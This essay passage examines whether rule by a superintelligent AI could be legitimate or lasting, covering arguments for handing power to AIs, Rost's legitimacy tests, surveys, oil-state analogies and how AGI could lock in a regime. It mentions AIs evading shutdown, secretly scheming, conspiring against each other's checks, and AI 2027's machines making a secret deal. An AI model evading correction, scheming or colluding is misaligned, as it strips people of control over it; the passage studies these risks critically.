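The strongest objection to Sparrow's argument is that people might be able to dismiss the machine. He names the ability to overthrow a government as the ultimate check on its power, and people who could dismiss the machine would have that check. He replies that the literature on superintelligence treats it as "an article of faith" that such a machine could defeat attempts to limit it. His argument therefore applies fully to irrevocable rule. Whether it also applies to revocable rule depends on whether people could in fact remove such a machine, a technical question that this assumption doesn't settle.

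According to Rost, a superintelligence might come to accept dismissal because it values accepting correction, because physical or software constraints force it to, or because it concludes for itself that keeping people's trust makes for good government. In the first and third cases it leaves office because it is willing to, so Sparrow would say that people still depend on its will.

This standard may be too strict, since it would condemn some governments that most people consider free. In a stable democracy, the army could depose the elected government but doesn't, partly because its officers don't want to, and few citizens think of themselves as the army's slaves. A better reason for concern is that a single machine, unlike an army, has no soldiers who could refuse to join a coup. Several independent systems that could each stop the others would be more like an army, as long as they didn't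 conspire.

Sparrow also admits that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. Most people would surely agree if the alternative were extinction. Domination is then very bad but not always unacceptable, and his argument doesn't establish how much disease or poverty people should tolerate to avoid it.

### The case for handing over power on purpose

Some people favour rule by machines despite that drawback. The fullest recent argument is *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), by Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog. He wrote it as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, which published it in June 2026 as a personal guest post. It proposes that AI systems eventually make nearly all high-stakes decisions, and that they study moral questions and change their priorities when the arguments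 require it, rather than simply apply today's values.

He gives three reasons. Developers can aim for virtue when they design an AI, whereas no such aim guided human evolution. A superintelligence would understand difficult choices better, and it could make them fast enough to keep up with rapidly changing technology. He adds that human judgement has a poor record, since almost every past society practised some cruelty that now seems obvious, and that it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception. He suggests that today's blind spots may include the suffering of wild animals and the possible suffering of digital minds.

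He would wait until the machines met six conditions:

- strong evidence that they are not secretly scheming
- real skill at philosophy, which professional philosophers could help to judge
- willingness to go on revising their values
- stable preferences that change only for good reasons
- intelligence far beyond people's before they take over most decisions
- a good record on smaller matters, such as running a company

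#### How much depends on guesses

He compares three possible futures. In the best, someone directs the world's resources by the correct moral theory. In the second, someone directs them by a fair compromise between reasonable theories. For example, if half of humanity would on reflection want the greatest total welfare and the rest would split between two other views, an AI would act like a parliament with seats in those proportions. In the third, which he expects if people stay in charge, nobody directs resources by any moral theory. He guesses that the second future has less than 10% of the value of the first, and the third less than 10% of the value of the second.

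If the best future is worth 100, a future under human control is then worth less than 1. A handover with a 5% chance of the best future and a 95% chance of a worthless one would still be worth 5 on average, more than five times as much as humans staying in charge. Bentham's Bulldog does not recommend such a gamble, and his conditions are meant to prevent it. But readers should be suspicious of estimates that favor a 95% chance of losing everything. Most of the gap in value between the two futures comes from his expectation that people would not fill space with enormous numbers of happy digital minds, and many people wouldn't count that as a failure.

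#### Losing the vote

One objection is that a handover would disenfranchise people. He answers that digital minds may one day vastly outnumber people, so denying those minds a voice would disenfranchise far more beings. Granting them political rights, however, would amount to a handover by ordinary liberal means. He also suggests a compromise in which people keep control of the solar system and AIs decide what happens elsewhere. He doubts that everyone has a right to take part in decisions they know little about, since nobody thinks voters should choose cancer treatments.

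The first answer depends on whether such minds would be conscious and on who makes them. A reader commenting on Forethought's site objects that powerful companies and states would mass-produce AI voters loyal to them. Bentham's Bulldog replies that AIs controlled by a company wouldn't be the wise and virtuous ones he has in mind. The reader answers that a company could build virtuous AIs, wait until they held power, and then use its access to rewrite them. This is hard to rebut, and such a company would capture every institution at once. Bentham's Bulldog proposes an international project, or a rule that rival companies' AIs must all agree on a plan. Either would make such a takeover harder, but neither would last unless every former owner really lost access.

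#### Keeping a human veto

He rejects leaving people with a veto, arguing that giving a beginner a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves wouldn't improve Carlsen's play. But the beginner and Carlsen both know what winning at chess means, and they want the same thing. In politics, a veto also protects people from an adviser who is very good at pursuing the wrong goal.

He does want an early handover to be reversible through a legal procedure. But he questions why human power that may pass to AI should be less risky than AI power that may pass to people, given that human rulers have also entrenched terrible institutions. The two cases differ because people who keep power this year can still hand it over next year, but if they hand it over this year, they can get it back only if the machine cooperates. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests keeping human institutions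 running during a handover because the AIs might hand decisions back, which it presents as likely enough to justify the trouble.

#### Recognising a good philosopher

The handover also requires knowing that the machines are good at ethics. On Forethought's site, one reader posted an AI-written objection that philosophers have no agreed answers against which to check the machines, and another called the existence of moral truths an unsupported assumption. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, concedes that philosophical answers generally can't be verified but thinks it reasonably likely that AI could become good at philosophy anyway. He has discussed training AIs with different rules of reasoning to see whether they converge. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for Forethought's podcast, doubts that AIs can evaluate their own philosophy as well as the plan requires.

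If AIs converged on the same answers, that would be some evidence that the answers were right, but AIs that had learned from the same books could share the same mistakes. Also, if developers reward arguments that people find convincing, they may get an AI that is superb at persuasion but lacks wise judgment, and the people deciding whether to hand over power would be unable to tell the difference.

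People might also hand over decisions without noticing. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) distinguishes between trusting an AI that could betray people and letting it make the decisions. A reader asks about a president who makes every decision himself but relies on an AI for all his briefings. This president has lost much of his power while still in office, like the physician who signs the list of intensive-care patients without reading it.

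### Rost's six tests

Rost asks whether a much more modest arrangement could be legitimate. He imagines a superintelligence with one limited job, such as checking that countries keep their treaties. Human governments keep all other powers, can suspend or dismiss the machine, and must renew its mandate regularly. He also assumes that the machine at least tries to do its job. He then applies six tests from political theory and AI safety, and considers the arrangement inadequate if it fails any one of them.

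| Test | Existing institution he examines | Problem with a superintelligence | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: can citizens accept the reasons for its power? | Sentencing software in Wisconsin | Nobody can follow its reasons | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability: can anyone demand answers and impose penalties? | Central banks | Overseers can't judge its answers | Depends on technical progress |
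| Corrigibility: can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | It may be able to evade control | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination: can people effectively contest its decisions? | European Commission | It could interfere at will | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity: does it decide only what lower levels can't? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Its job keeps growing | Structural failure that better institutions might repair |
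| Resilience: can society cope if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Too much depends on one system | Structural failure that better institutions might repair |

An expert body is normally subject to several checks. A central bank may explain itself poorly, but legislators can still question its governor, compare inflation with the target and appoint someone else. If one check is weak, the others still work. Rost's most original point is that these checks would fail together under a superintelligence, because each depends on people being able to judge the machine's work for themselves. For example, a parliament that couldn't understand the machine's answers also wouldn't know when to penalise it.

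A Roman dictator had nearly unlimited power for up to six months. Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, dealt with the military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. But he was only one man, and he had to go on living among Romans who expected him to step down.

Subsidiarity means leaving decisions to the lowest level that can handle them. Rost describes three ways in which the machine's limited job could grow. Parliaments might see how well it monitors treaties and vote to give it trade disputes, then water rights, and each vote could be democratic. It might exceed its powers in an emergency and receive approval afterwards because it succeeded. Or the boundaries of its job might be too vague to hold, since trade affects water and water affects farming. He suggests constitutional limits that are hard to change, emergency rules agreed in advance and independent bodies to settle boundary disputes.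 Several machines that check each other would reduce dependence on one system.

Rost thinks no such redesign would repair the other two structural failures. He thinks it would still be unclear how to justify power by reasons that its subjects can't understand, and what it means to contest the decisions of an agent that will always outperform its challengers. Existing theories assume that rulers and subjects have roughly the same kind of mind, which he thinks philosophers never had to state because it was always true.

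Rost argues convincingly that another committee wouldn't help people judge something none of its members can understand. It is less clear that a new theory would help. Pettit's theory already plainly implies that a machine nobody can stop dominates people. A new theory under which they counted as free might just have a lower standard. If engineers could build a machine that people could reliably dismiss, much of the domination would disappear without any change in the theory. Rost classes corrigibility as a technical problem and non-domination as a theoretical one, but non-domination depends heavily on corrigibility.

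The failure of public reason may also be less fundamental than Rost suggests. He accepts that it would become a technical problem if a superintelligence's reasoning were merely opaque. The problem would shrink further if people could check many results without following the reasoning. That would leave the large, slow decisions that people can't check, like the closing of the mines. For those, it may be most sensible to refuse the machine the power to decide, which requires no new theory. Rost himself suggests limiting its job to areas where people can assess outcomes.

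He also faces the objection that his tests decide the matter in advance, since a machine defined as beyond human understanding must fail tests that require people to understand it. He replies that the tests give mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks doing rather well. This shows that passing is possible, but not that the tests are fair to a ruler unlike any before. Someone who thinks good results make a government legitimate can still reject the tests and the democratic values behind them, but would have to explain how anyone could know that the results were good.

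### What the public would accept

People may accept a ruler that philosophers consider illegitimate, or reject one that meets all their criteria. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, in which power is legitimate if the people subject to it widely believe that it is rightful. Good performance doesn't guarantee that belief. Social media gave far more people a chance to speak, yet the public came to ask why a few companies should set the rules. Abiri recommends placing rule-making in institutions people already recognise, giving reasons in familiar forms, and guaranteeing an impartial review of decisions. The Albanian court went some way towards this by insisting that an official remain accountable for whatever Diella does.

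The best-known survey appears to show strong support for AI politicians. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021) reports that 51% of Europeans favoured replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm, as did 75% of Chinese respondents, 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. Support within Europe was highest in Spain, at 66%. More than 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34 were in favour, while most over 55 were against.

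The question asked how people would feel about reducing the number of parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". This wording matters a lot because it promised respondents a good result, which sceptics doubt. The question also didn't offer "don't know" as an answer. Only 16% of Europeans and 4% of Britons were strongly in favour. According to Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021), the researchers questioned 2,769 people in eleven countries, or about 250 per country if evenly spread. With samples of that size, each national figure could be off by about six percentage points through chance alone.

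Respondents also seemed less keen on AI in their own affairs. Only about a third of Europeans would rather have an AI than a civil servant decide on their welfare payments. When IE University asked what would most improve their belief in democracy, Europeans put ending corruption first. Some of the 51% were probably expressing distrust of politicians more than confidence in AI. IE University's *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* found in 2019 that a quarter would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country. That survey asked a different question in a different set of countries, so the two figures don't show that support doubled.

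Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*, a newer American poll conducted in late 2025 with the Heartland Institute, a conservative think tank, asked about something much closer to machine rule. It asked likely voters aged 18 to 39 about taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI control most public policy decisions. Of these voters, 41% were in favour and 49% were opposed, and strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters by 35% to 21%. That is still remarkable support for such a drastic proposal, but it comes from the age group most likely to favour it.

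Other surveys suggest that people like AI best as an assistant. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports that people in the UK and Japan were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resisted giving democratic decisions to machines. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans who should read their medical scans if AI had proved more accurate than people. 3% chose AI alone, while 81% wanted both an AI and a human. If people want a human involved even in reading a scan, which has a right answer and raises no question of who should rule, they will probably want one in government too.

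Even a large majority for machine rule wouldn't settle whether it was legitimate. Suppose 60% of voters approve it in a fair referendum. If the decision can be reversed, the other 40% can campaign to end it, as they can with any policy they lose on. If it can't, the majority has given away the votes of its opponents and of everyone too young to take part, as well as its own.

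## Whether such an arrangement would last

Voters can't make an arrangement last by declaring it permanent. A machine-run society that treats everyone well today might stop doing so under its next owners or the next version of the machine. A cruel one might collapse, as most tyrannies have. Preserving a good arrangement and ending a bad one are separate problems, and a measure that helps with one can make the other harder. For example, an army that never disobeys would protect a tyrant as well as it would protect a fair constitution.

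### Why governments look after people

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) give two reasons why powerful organisations look after ordinary people. People bring in money, usually as taxpayers or workers, and they can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that builds a school gets some of the cost back, because educated people earn more and pay more tax. Silicon Valley companies offer engineers free meals and laundry because a competitor might otherwise hire them.

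The first reason disappears if AI does all the work. The government would then get its money from AI companies, and a new power station would bring in more than a new school. *The Intelligence Curse* accepts the objection some people raise, that parents will always want human teachers for their children, but points out that somebody has to fund the schools. The government would no longer gain by funding them, and parents without wages couldn't afford to.

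### What happened in oil states

Some governments, known as rentier states, already earn much of their money from oil or minerals, without their citizens' help. They tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth more than $24 trillion, but an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Its wars and unstable governments might have kept it poor in any case, so it is imperfect evidence of the resource curse.

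Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison, which Drago and Laine take from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then spent decades under a single autocrat. Both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person from 1995 to 2014. Oman expanded its public services quickly, and its child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the president's circle kept the money, and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, down from 263. Irwin and colleagues write that most people in Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's figures.

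Eibl and Hertog expect autocrats with oil money to keep it for themselves unless they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan took power during an armed rebellion in the south, so he had good reason to fear one. His generosity therefore fits the second of Drago and Laine's reasons. They doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones. A ruler who gave way to a threat could also return to repression once it had passed.

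Norway is the best-known exception. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and Norwegians rank among the happiest people in the world. But Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials and a critical press when it found oil. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden doubts that other countries can easily copy it. In a 2019 study that Drago and Laine cite, Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

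This is decent evidence for building strong institutions before the money arrives. But democracies that found oil may also have been richer and better educated than other countries, so democracy may not fully explain why they did better. Drago and Laine suggest that a government's sources of revenue will show when AI is having the same effect as oil. However, Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and the Democratic Republic of Congo gets about a third from mining, so the share alone is a poor predictor of how people will fare.

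Every oil state has needed people. Norway's government has always needed Norwegians to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and Equatorial Guinea's president still needs guards. Oil also runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries. Saudi Arabia is trying to do so, and has reformed its treatment of women at the same time. A government with AI would have neither of these reasons to invest in its citizens, so the problem would probably be worse than it is in oil states.

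### Countries that support people who don't work

Trammell and Ho think this reasoning may be too fatalistic. They accept that the Industrial Revolution helped democracy and the welfare state by bringing literate workers together in cities, where they could organise strikes. But nearly every developed country now makes large payments to people whose labour employers don't value much, including the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly. Such payments would not necessarily stop if the group receiving them grew.

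Pensioners are a rather weak example, because they vote in large numbers and most workers expect to become pensioners themselves. People with severe disabilities from birth are a stronger example, because rich countries support them even though they are too few to decide elections and could hardly stage a revolt. But the taxpayers who fund that support know that they or their children could need it. Owners of machines might not have this worry, and they would be supporting almost everyone else.

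Competition between countries could also make the payments harder to sustain. Suppose two countries reinvest everything their machines produce and grow by 30% a year. If one of them gives 5% of its output to its citizens each year, its growth falls to 28.5%, and after 50 years its economy is only 56% as large as its rival's. But if it gives them a fixed amount each year, equal to 5% of output in the first year, it never falls more than about 5% behind, because the payment soon becomes a tiny fraction of output. A country could therefore afford to guarantee a generous minimum income much more easily than to pay out a constant share of a fast-growing economy.

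### A repeated game between owners

Trammell and Ho compare continued support for non-workers to paying taxes. A rich citizen who cheats on taxes faces a legal system that other taxpayers fund. Those taxpayers pay because they would face the same treatment if they cheated. A simple game illustrates how this could work among the owners of machines, though it isn't a forecast.

Each owner gains *G* a year from the others' cooperation, perhaps because they sell him parts and respect his property. Each also pays a transfer *t* to people without capital. An owner who refuses to pay enjoys the others' cooperation for the rest of that year, and then they shut him out for good. He values each year's income at a fraction *δ* of the previous year's. If he always pays, the arrangement is worth (*G* − *t*)/(1 − *δ*) to him, and if he refuses, it is worth *G*. Paying is therefore worthwhile if

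*t* ≤ *δG*.

Suppose *δ* is 0.95 and the transfer is 10. If cooperation is worth 20 a year to an owner, he would pay up to 19, so the transfer continues. If its value falls to 5, he would pay at most 4.75, and the transfer ends. Better machines could cause that fall by letting each owner make his own parts and guard his own property, so the payments could end even as every owner became richer.

The game leaves out the easiest way for owners to escape the transfer. If they all agreed to stop paying on the same day and kept trading with each other, each would be 10 a year better off and nobody would punish anyone. The game also assumes that owners will shut out a defector even when they lose his business, which is doubtful if he is the biggest producer of chips. It also leaves out owners who would pay out of kindness. The people receiving the money can't act in the game, because they have no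 vote, no police and no way to strike. Democratic institutions would have to supply these missing parts.

### How a bad order could become permanent

Tyrannies have ended when the ruler died and his successors changed course, when soldiers and officials stopped obeying, or when a foreign power defeated them in war. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how AGI could prevent all three.

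A regime would first have to preserve its goals exactly. Suppose it writes its rules in a million bits and keeps eleven copies in different places. Each bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong in a year, and once a year a computer compares the copies and restores any bit that differs from the majority. A rule changes only if the same bit goes wrong in at least six copies in the same year. Over a million years, the chance of this happening to any bit is about 1 in 2,000. More copies would reduce the chance further, though never to zero. The calculation assumes that no virus or saboteur alters many copies at once.

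Even a perfectly preserved text needs interpretation. Rules that reserve public office for one family may leave unclear whether a clone counts as a member. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing digital minds along with the text. A regime could then run an unchanged copy of its original interpreter whenever a difficult case arose, and get the answer its founders would have got.

The regime would also need enforcers that don't die or defect. A human guard grows old and may one day refuse an order. AI guards could share the regime's goals and check one another for faults, and the regime could replace a faulty guard with a fresh copy. Finally, the regime would need to have no outside rival strong enough to defeat it. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for millions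 of years.

This is a claim about what would be possible, and it depends on engineers being able to give AGI stable, well-understood goals. The same technology could also preserve a good order. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* summarises a later paper, *Persistent Path-Dependence*, which adds other developments that could fix the future for a very long time, such as immortal rulers, newly designed kinds of beings and the settlement of space. It describes some of these mechanisms as fairly likely to be developed within our lifetimes, but doesn't express much confidence that such events will occur.

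#### Caplan's succession problem

Before AI looked like a practical way to enforce totalitarian rule, *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) considered whether such rule could last. In excerpts published on Econlib (2005), Caplan calls succession "the key to longevity". A totalitarian state needs capable future leaders, and as long as freer countries exist, it has to let them learn from those countries or fall dangerously behind. But people who see life in a freer country may lose faith in their own system. Caplan therefore worried most about technology that would solve the succession problem and about movement towards a world government, which would leave no freer countries to learn from.

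AI might solve his dilemma without a world government. A machine could study foreign technology in place of people who might envy foreigners their freedom, and it could advise an ignorant heir well enough to keep him in power.

In a passage quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He admitted that this involved a lot of guesswork, and he made the estimate long before current AI systems existed. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that such a regime would first need to dominate a large part of the world, and then eliminate foreign competition, resistance at home, and political and social change. AI could make the second stage much easier, but a regime might well fail at the first.

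### Evidence from China

China provides unusually detailed evidence on whether AI helps an autocracy stay in control. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They combined these with nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts and a list of 7,837 firms that produce facial-recognition AI. They then tracked unrest and purchases by quarter in each prefecture, an administrative area below the province.

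When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases of facial-recognition AI by the local police and other security agencies rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher than usual before the unrest, so the agencies were probably reacting to it. To rule out other causes, such as a growing economy that brought both protests and bigger police budgets, Beraja and colleagues also looked at unrest they could predict from the weather and from protests elsewhere in China on the same day. With this method, the effect was between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

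The technology also seems to have reduced unrest. In prefectures whose security agencies had already bought more facial-recognition AI, weather that usually led to unrest led to less of it. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect. The agencies that bought more AI later hired fewer police officers and shifted towards skilled desk staff. This matters for lock-in because hiring fewer officers leaves fewer who could refuse an order.

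The firms benefited as well. Two years after a first contract that followed high unrest, they had produced about 49% more software than they otherwise would have, including products for ordinary businesses. They were also three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys AI to control its population can therefore help pay for the next generation of the technology.

Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, and they say the cycle could break down if, for example, firms stopped innovating for fear that the state would seize their property. The data cover only seven years and a single regime, so they can't show whether AI makes autocracies last longer. Human police also still have to act on what cameras record. The findings are good evidence that AI can help a government suppress unrest with fewer officers, which is one of the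 steps towards lock-in, but they fall far short of showing that a regime could last for millennia.

### What could still break it

A machine that governs for centuries has to keep learning, and learning may change its goals. Whatever goals today's neural networks have are spread through the same billions of numbers as their knowledge, so engineers have no separate file of goals to protect while the rest changes. A regime could ask a stored copy of the old machine to check each new version, but the copy would have to judge a much cleverer successor, which is the same problem people would have with a superintelligence. Changes in the machine's goals might soften a tyranny, but they could just as easily make it worse or ruin a good government.

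Error correction also cannot fix a goal that was wrong from the start. A planner that judges farmland by its harvests might slowly exhaust the soil, so that harvests stay high for eighty years and then collapse everywhere at once. Rost cites the political scientist James Scott, who found that the worst disasters of central planning combined four things: a state that reorganised nature and society, great confidence in rational planning, the power to impose a plan, and a public too weak to resist. Rule by a single superintelligence could easily have all four. A disaster might bring down a bad regime, but people who depended on it for food might die before they could replace it.

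Rival systems could restrain a regime even if nothing goes wrong inside it, but a rival may have no interest in how that regime treats its people. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese machines make a secret deal instead of restraining each other. A war between two superintelligences could kill the people one side wanted to free. Competition also threatens good arrangements if countries that spend less on their citizens grow faster.

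Disputes over succession have sometimes led to reform, even after rulers with immense power. Stalin was eventually followed by Nikita Khrushchev and Mao by Deng Xiaoping, both more reform-minded than their predecessors. Torigian (2023), in *A Hard Act to Follow*, disputes the usual account of how the two men won, but not that reform followed. If people controlled the machine, their heirs might quarrel over who could give it orders, and one side might promise the public more freedom in return for support. But public support would matter less if the machine did all the work and the fighting.

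Succession among human rulers therefore seems the most likely of these to end a bad regime within a century or so, since it requires neither a technical fault nor a foreign war. It wouldn't help if the rulers stopped ageing or if the machine ruled by itself. Every major upgrade to a ruling machine would be a kind of succession, though, and one could go as badly for people as Agent-4's does in *AI 2027*.

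### Expiry dates

A law could give the machine power for five years and require a vote to extend it. Rome limited its dictators' terms and forbade them to change the constitution. Modern emergency powers have often outlasted their emergencies. Rost cites John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, who argue that the rules for returning to normal tend to be weaker than the rules for granting the powers. If the machine's mandate continues until parliament ends it, a divided parliament will extend it by doing nothing, whereas if it lapses unless renewed, the machine's supporters have to win a new vote every five years.

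Even then, parliament will always renew the mandate if the alternative is a country without water or electricity. The vote would be a real choice only if enough people still knew how to run essential services without the machine. They could practise by running one region's services for a week each year, much as hospitals test their backup generators. Rost adds that the people who hold an override must be able to use it themselves. A shutdown procedure that only another superintelligence could carry out would give people no control.

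### Divided powers

The legislature, the courts and each region could have their own machines, and no single office could command all the drones. Rost cites the political economist Elinor Ostrom, whose work suggests that systems with many overlapping authorities are less likely to fail everywhere at once. If one region's planner exhausted the soil, other regions might still have grain.

Dividing power among several machines slows decisions in an emergency and can block good reforms along with bad ones. It would also protect people less than it seemed to if all the machines came from one developer and had the same hidden fault, or if they could conspire. Power is easier to divide before a machine fails than afterwards. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments added new layers of supervision, but Rost notes that the inequalities of power behind the old system limited how far they could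 reform it. A society that waited for its only machine to fail before dividing power would probably face the same difficulty.

### The right to leave

A right to leave is of little use to people who would lose their income by leaving. If they could keep their shares in the machines after leaving, they would have more reason to go, and the ruler would have more reason to keep them content. Places outside the ruler's control would also preserve other ways of running a society, which people at home could compare with their own. Caplan thought such comparisons made totalitarian rule harder to sustain.

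But free movement could also weaken a good arrangement. If the richest owners could take all their machines to a country with no transfers, those who stayed would have to pay more. A society might let people leave freely but tax very large fortunes when their owners leave.

### Citizens' control of machines

Citizens would have more power if they could switch off some of the machines themselves, as in Trammell and Ho's most extreme scheme. The repeated game shows how much difference this could make. Suppose citizens can shut down machines that earn an owner *D* a year, and do so permanently from the year after he refuses to pay. He then loses *D* as well as *G*, so paying is worthwhile if

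*t* ≤ *δ*(*G* + *D*).

With *G* at 5, the transfer of 10, which failed before, now survives if *D* is at least about 5.5. If all the owners refused together and went on trading with each other, they would lose only *D*, so *D* would have to be at least about 10.5 for the transfer to survive. The switches still give some protection against a joint refusal, because without them no owner would lose anything by joining one.

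The threat works only if owners believe it. Citizens who switched off a power station might cut off their own heating, and some would surely hope their neighbours would do it instead. Owners would also have a strong reason to remove the switches or build machines without them. Trammell and Ho warn that technical means of keeping control won't appear by default or for free, so citizens would need to demand them while they still had political influence.

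### Keeping a good order or keeping the power to change it

Each of these safeguards makes good arrangements less secure as well as bad ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often people would use their power well. Suppose they vote every five years, with a 1 in 100 chance each time of replacing a good arrangement with a bad one, and a 1 in 5 chance of replacing a bad one with a good one. In the long run, they would have a good arrangement about 95% of the time (0.2 / 0.21). Making the first arrangement permanent would be a better bet only for someone more than 95% sure that it was good.

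If voters were as likely to ruin a good arrangement as to repair a bad one, they would have a good one only half the time, and a permanent arrangement would look much more attractive. Supporters of machine rule who have a low opinion of voters may reason this way, but they would have to be confident in the first arrangement, which people would have designed with little experience of superintelligence.

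The calculation also changes if a bad arrangement can abolish the votes. If each vote carries a 1% risk of this, permanent bad rule becomes more likely than not within about 345 years. So the right to hold the next vote needs much stronger protection than any particular policy. Germany's parliament can similarly amend most of the constitution, but no majority may remove the protection of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy.

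A superintelligence could enforce a rule against abolishing democracy more reliably than any court. But it would have to decide what counted as abolishing democracy, and it might block a reform that people had good reason to want. One solution would be to let two successive parliaments overrule it, with an election in between. Sweden amends its constitution this way. The delay would give opponents time to defeat a rash change, and a majority that lasted through the election could still get what it wanted, provided the machine accepted the result.
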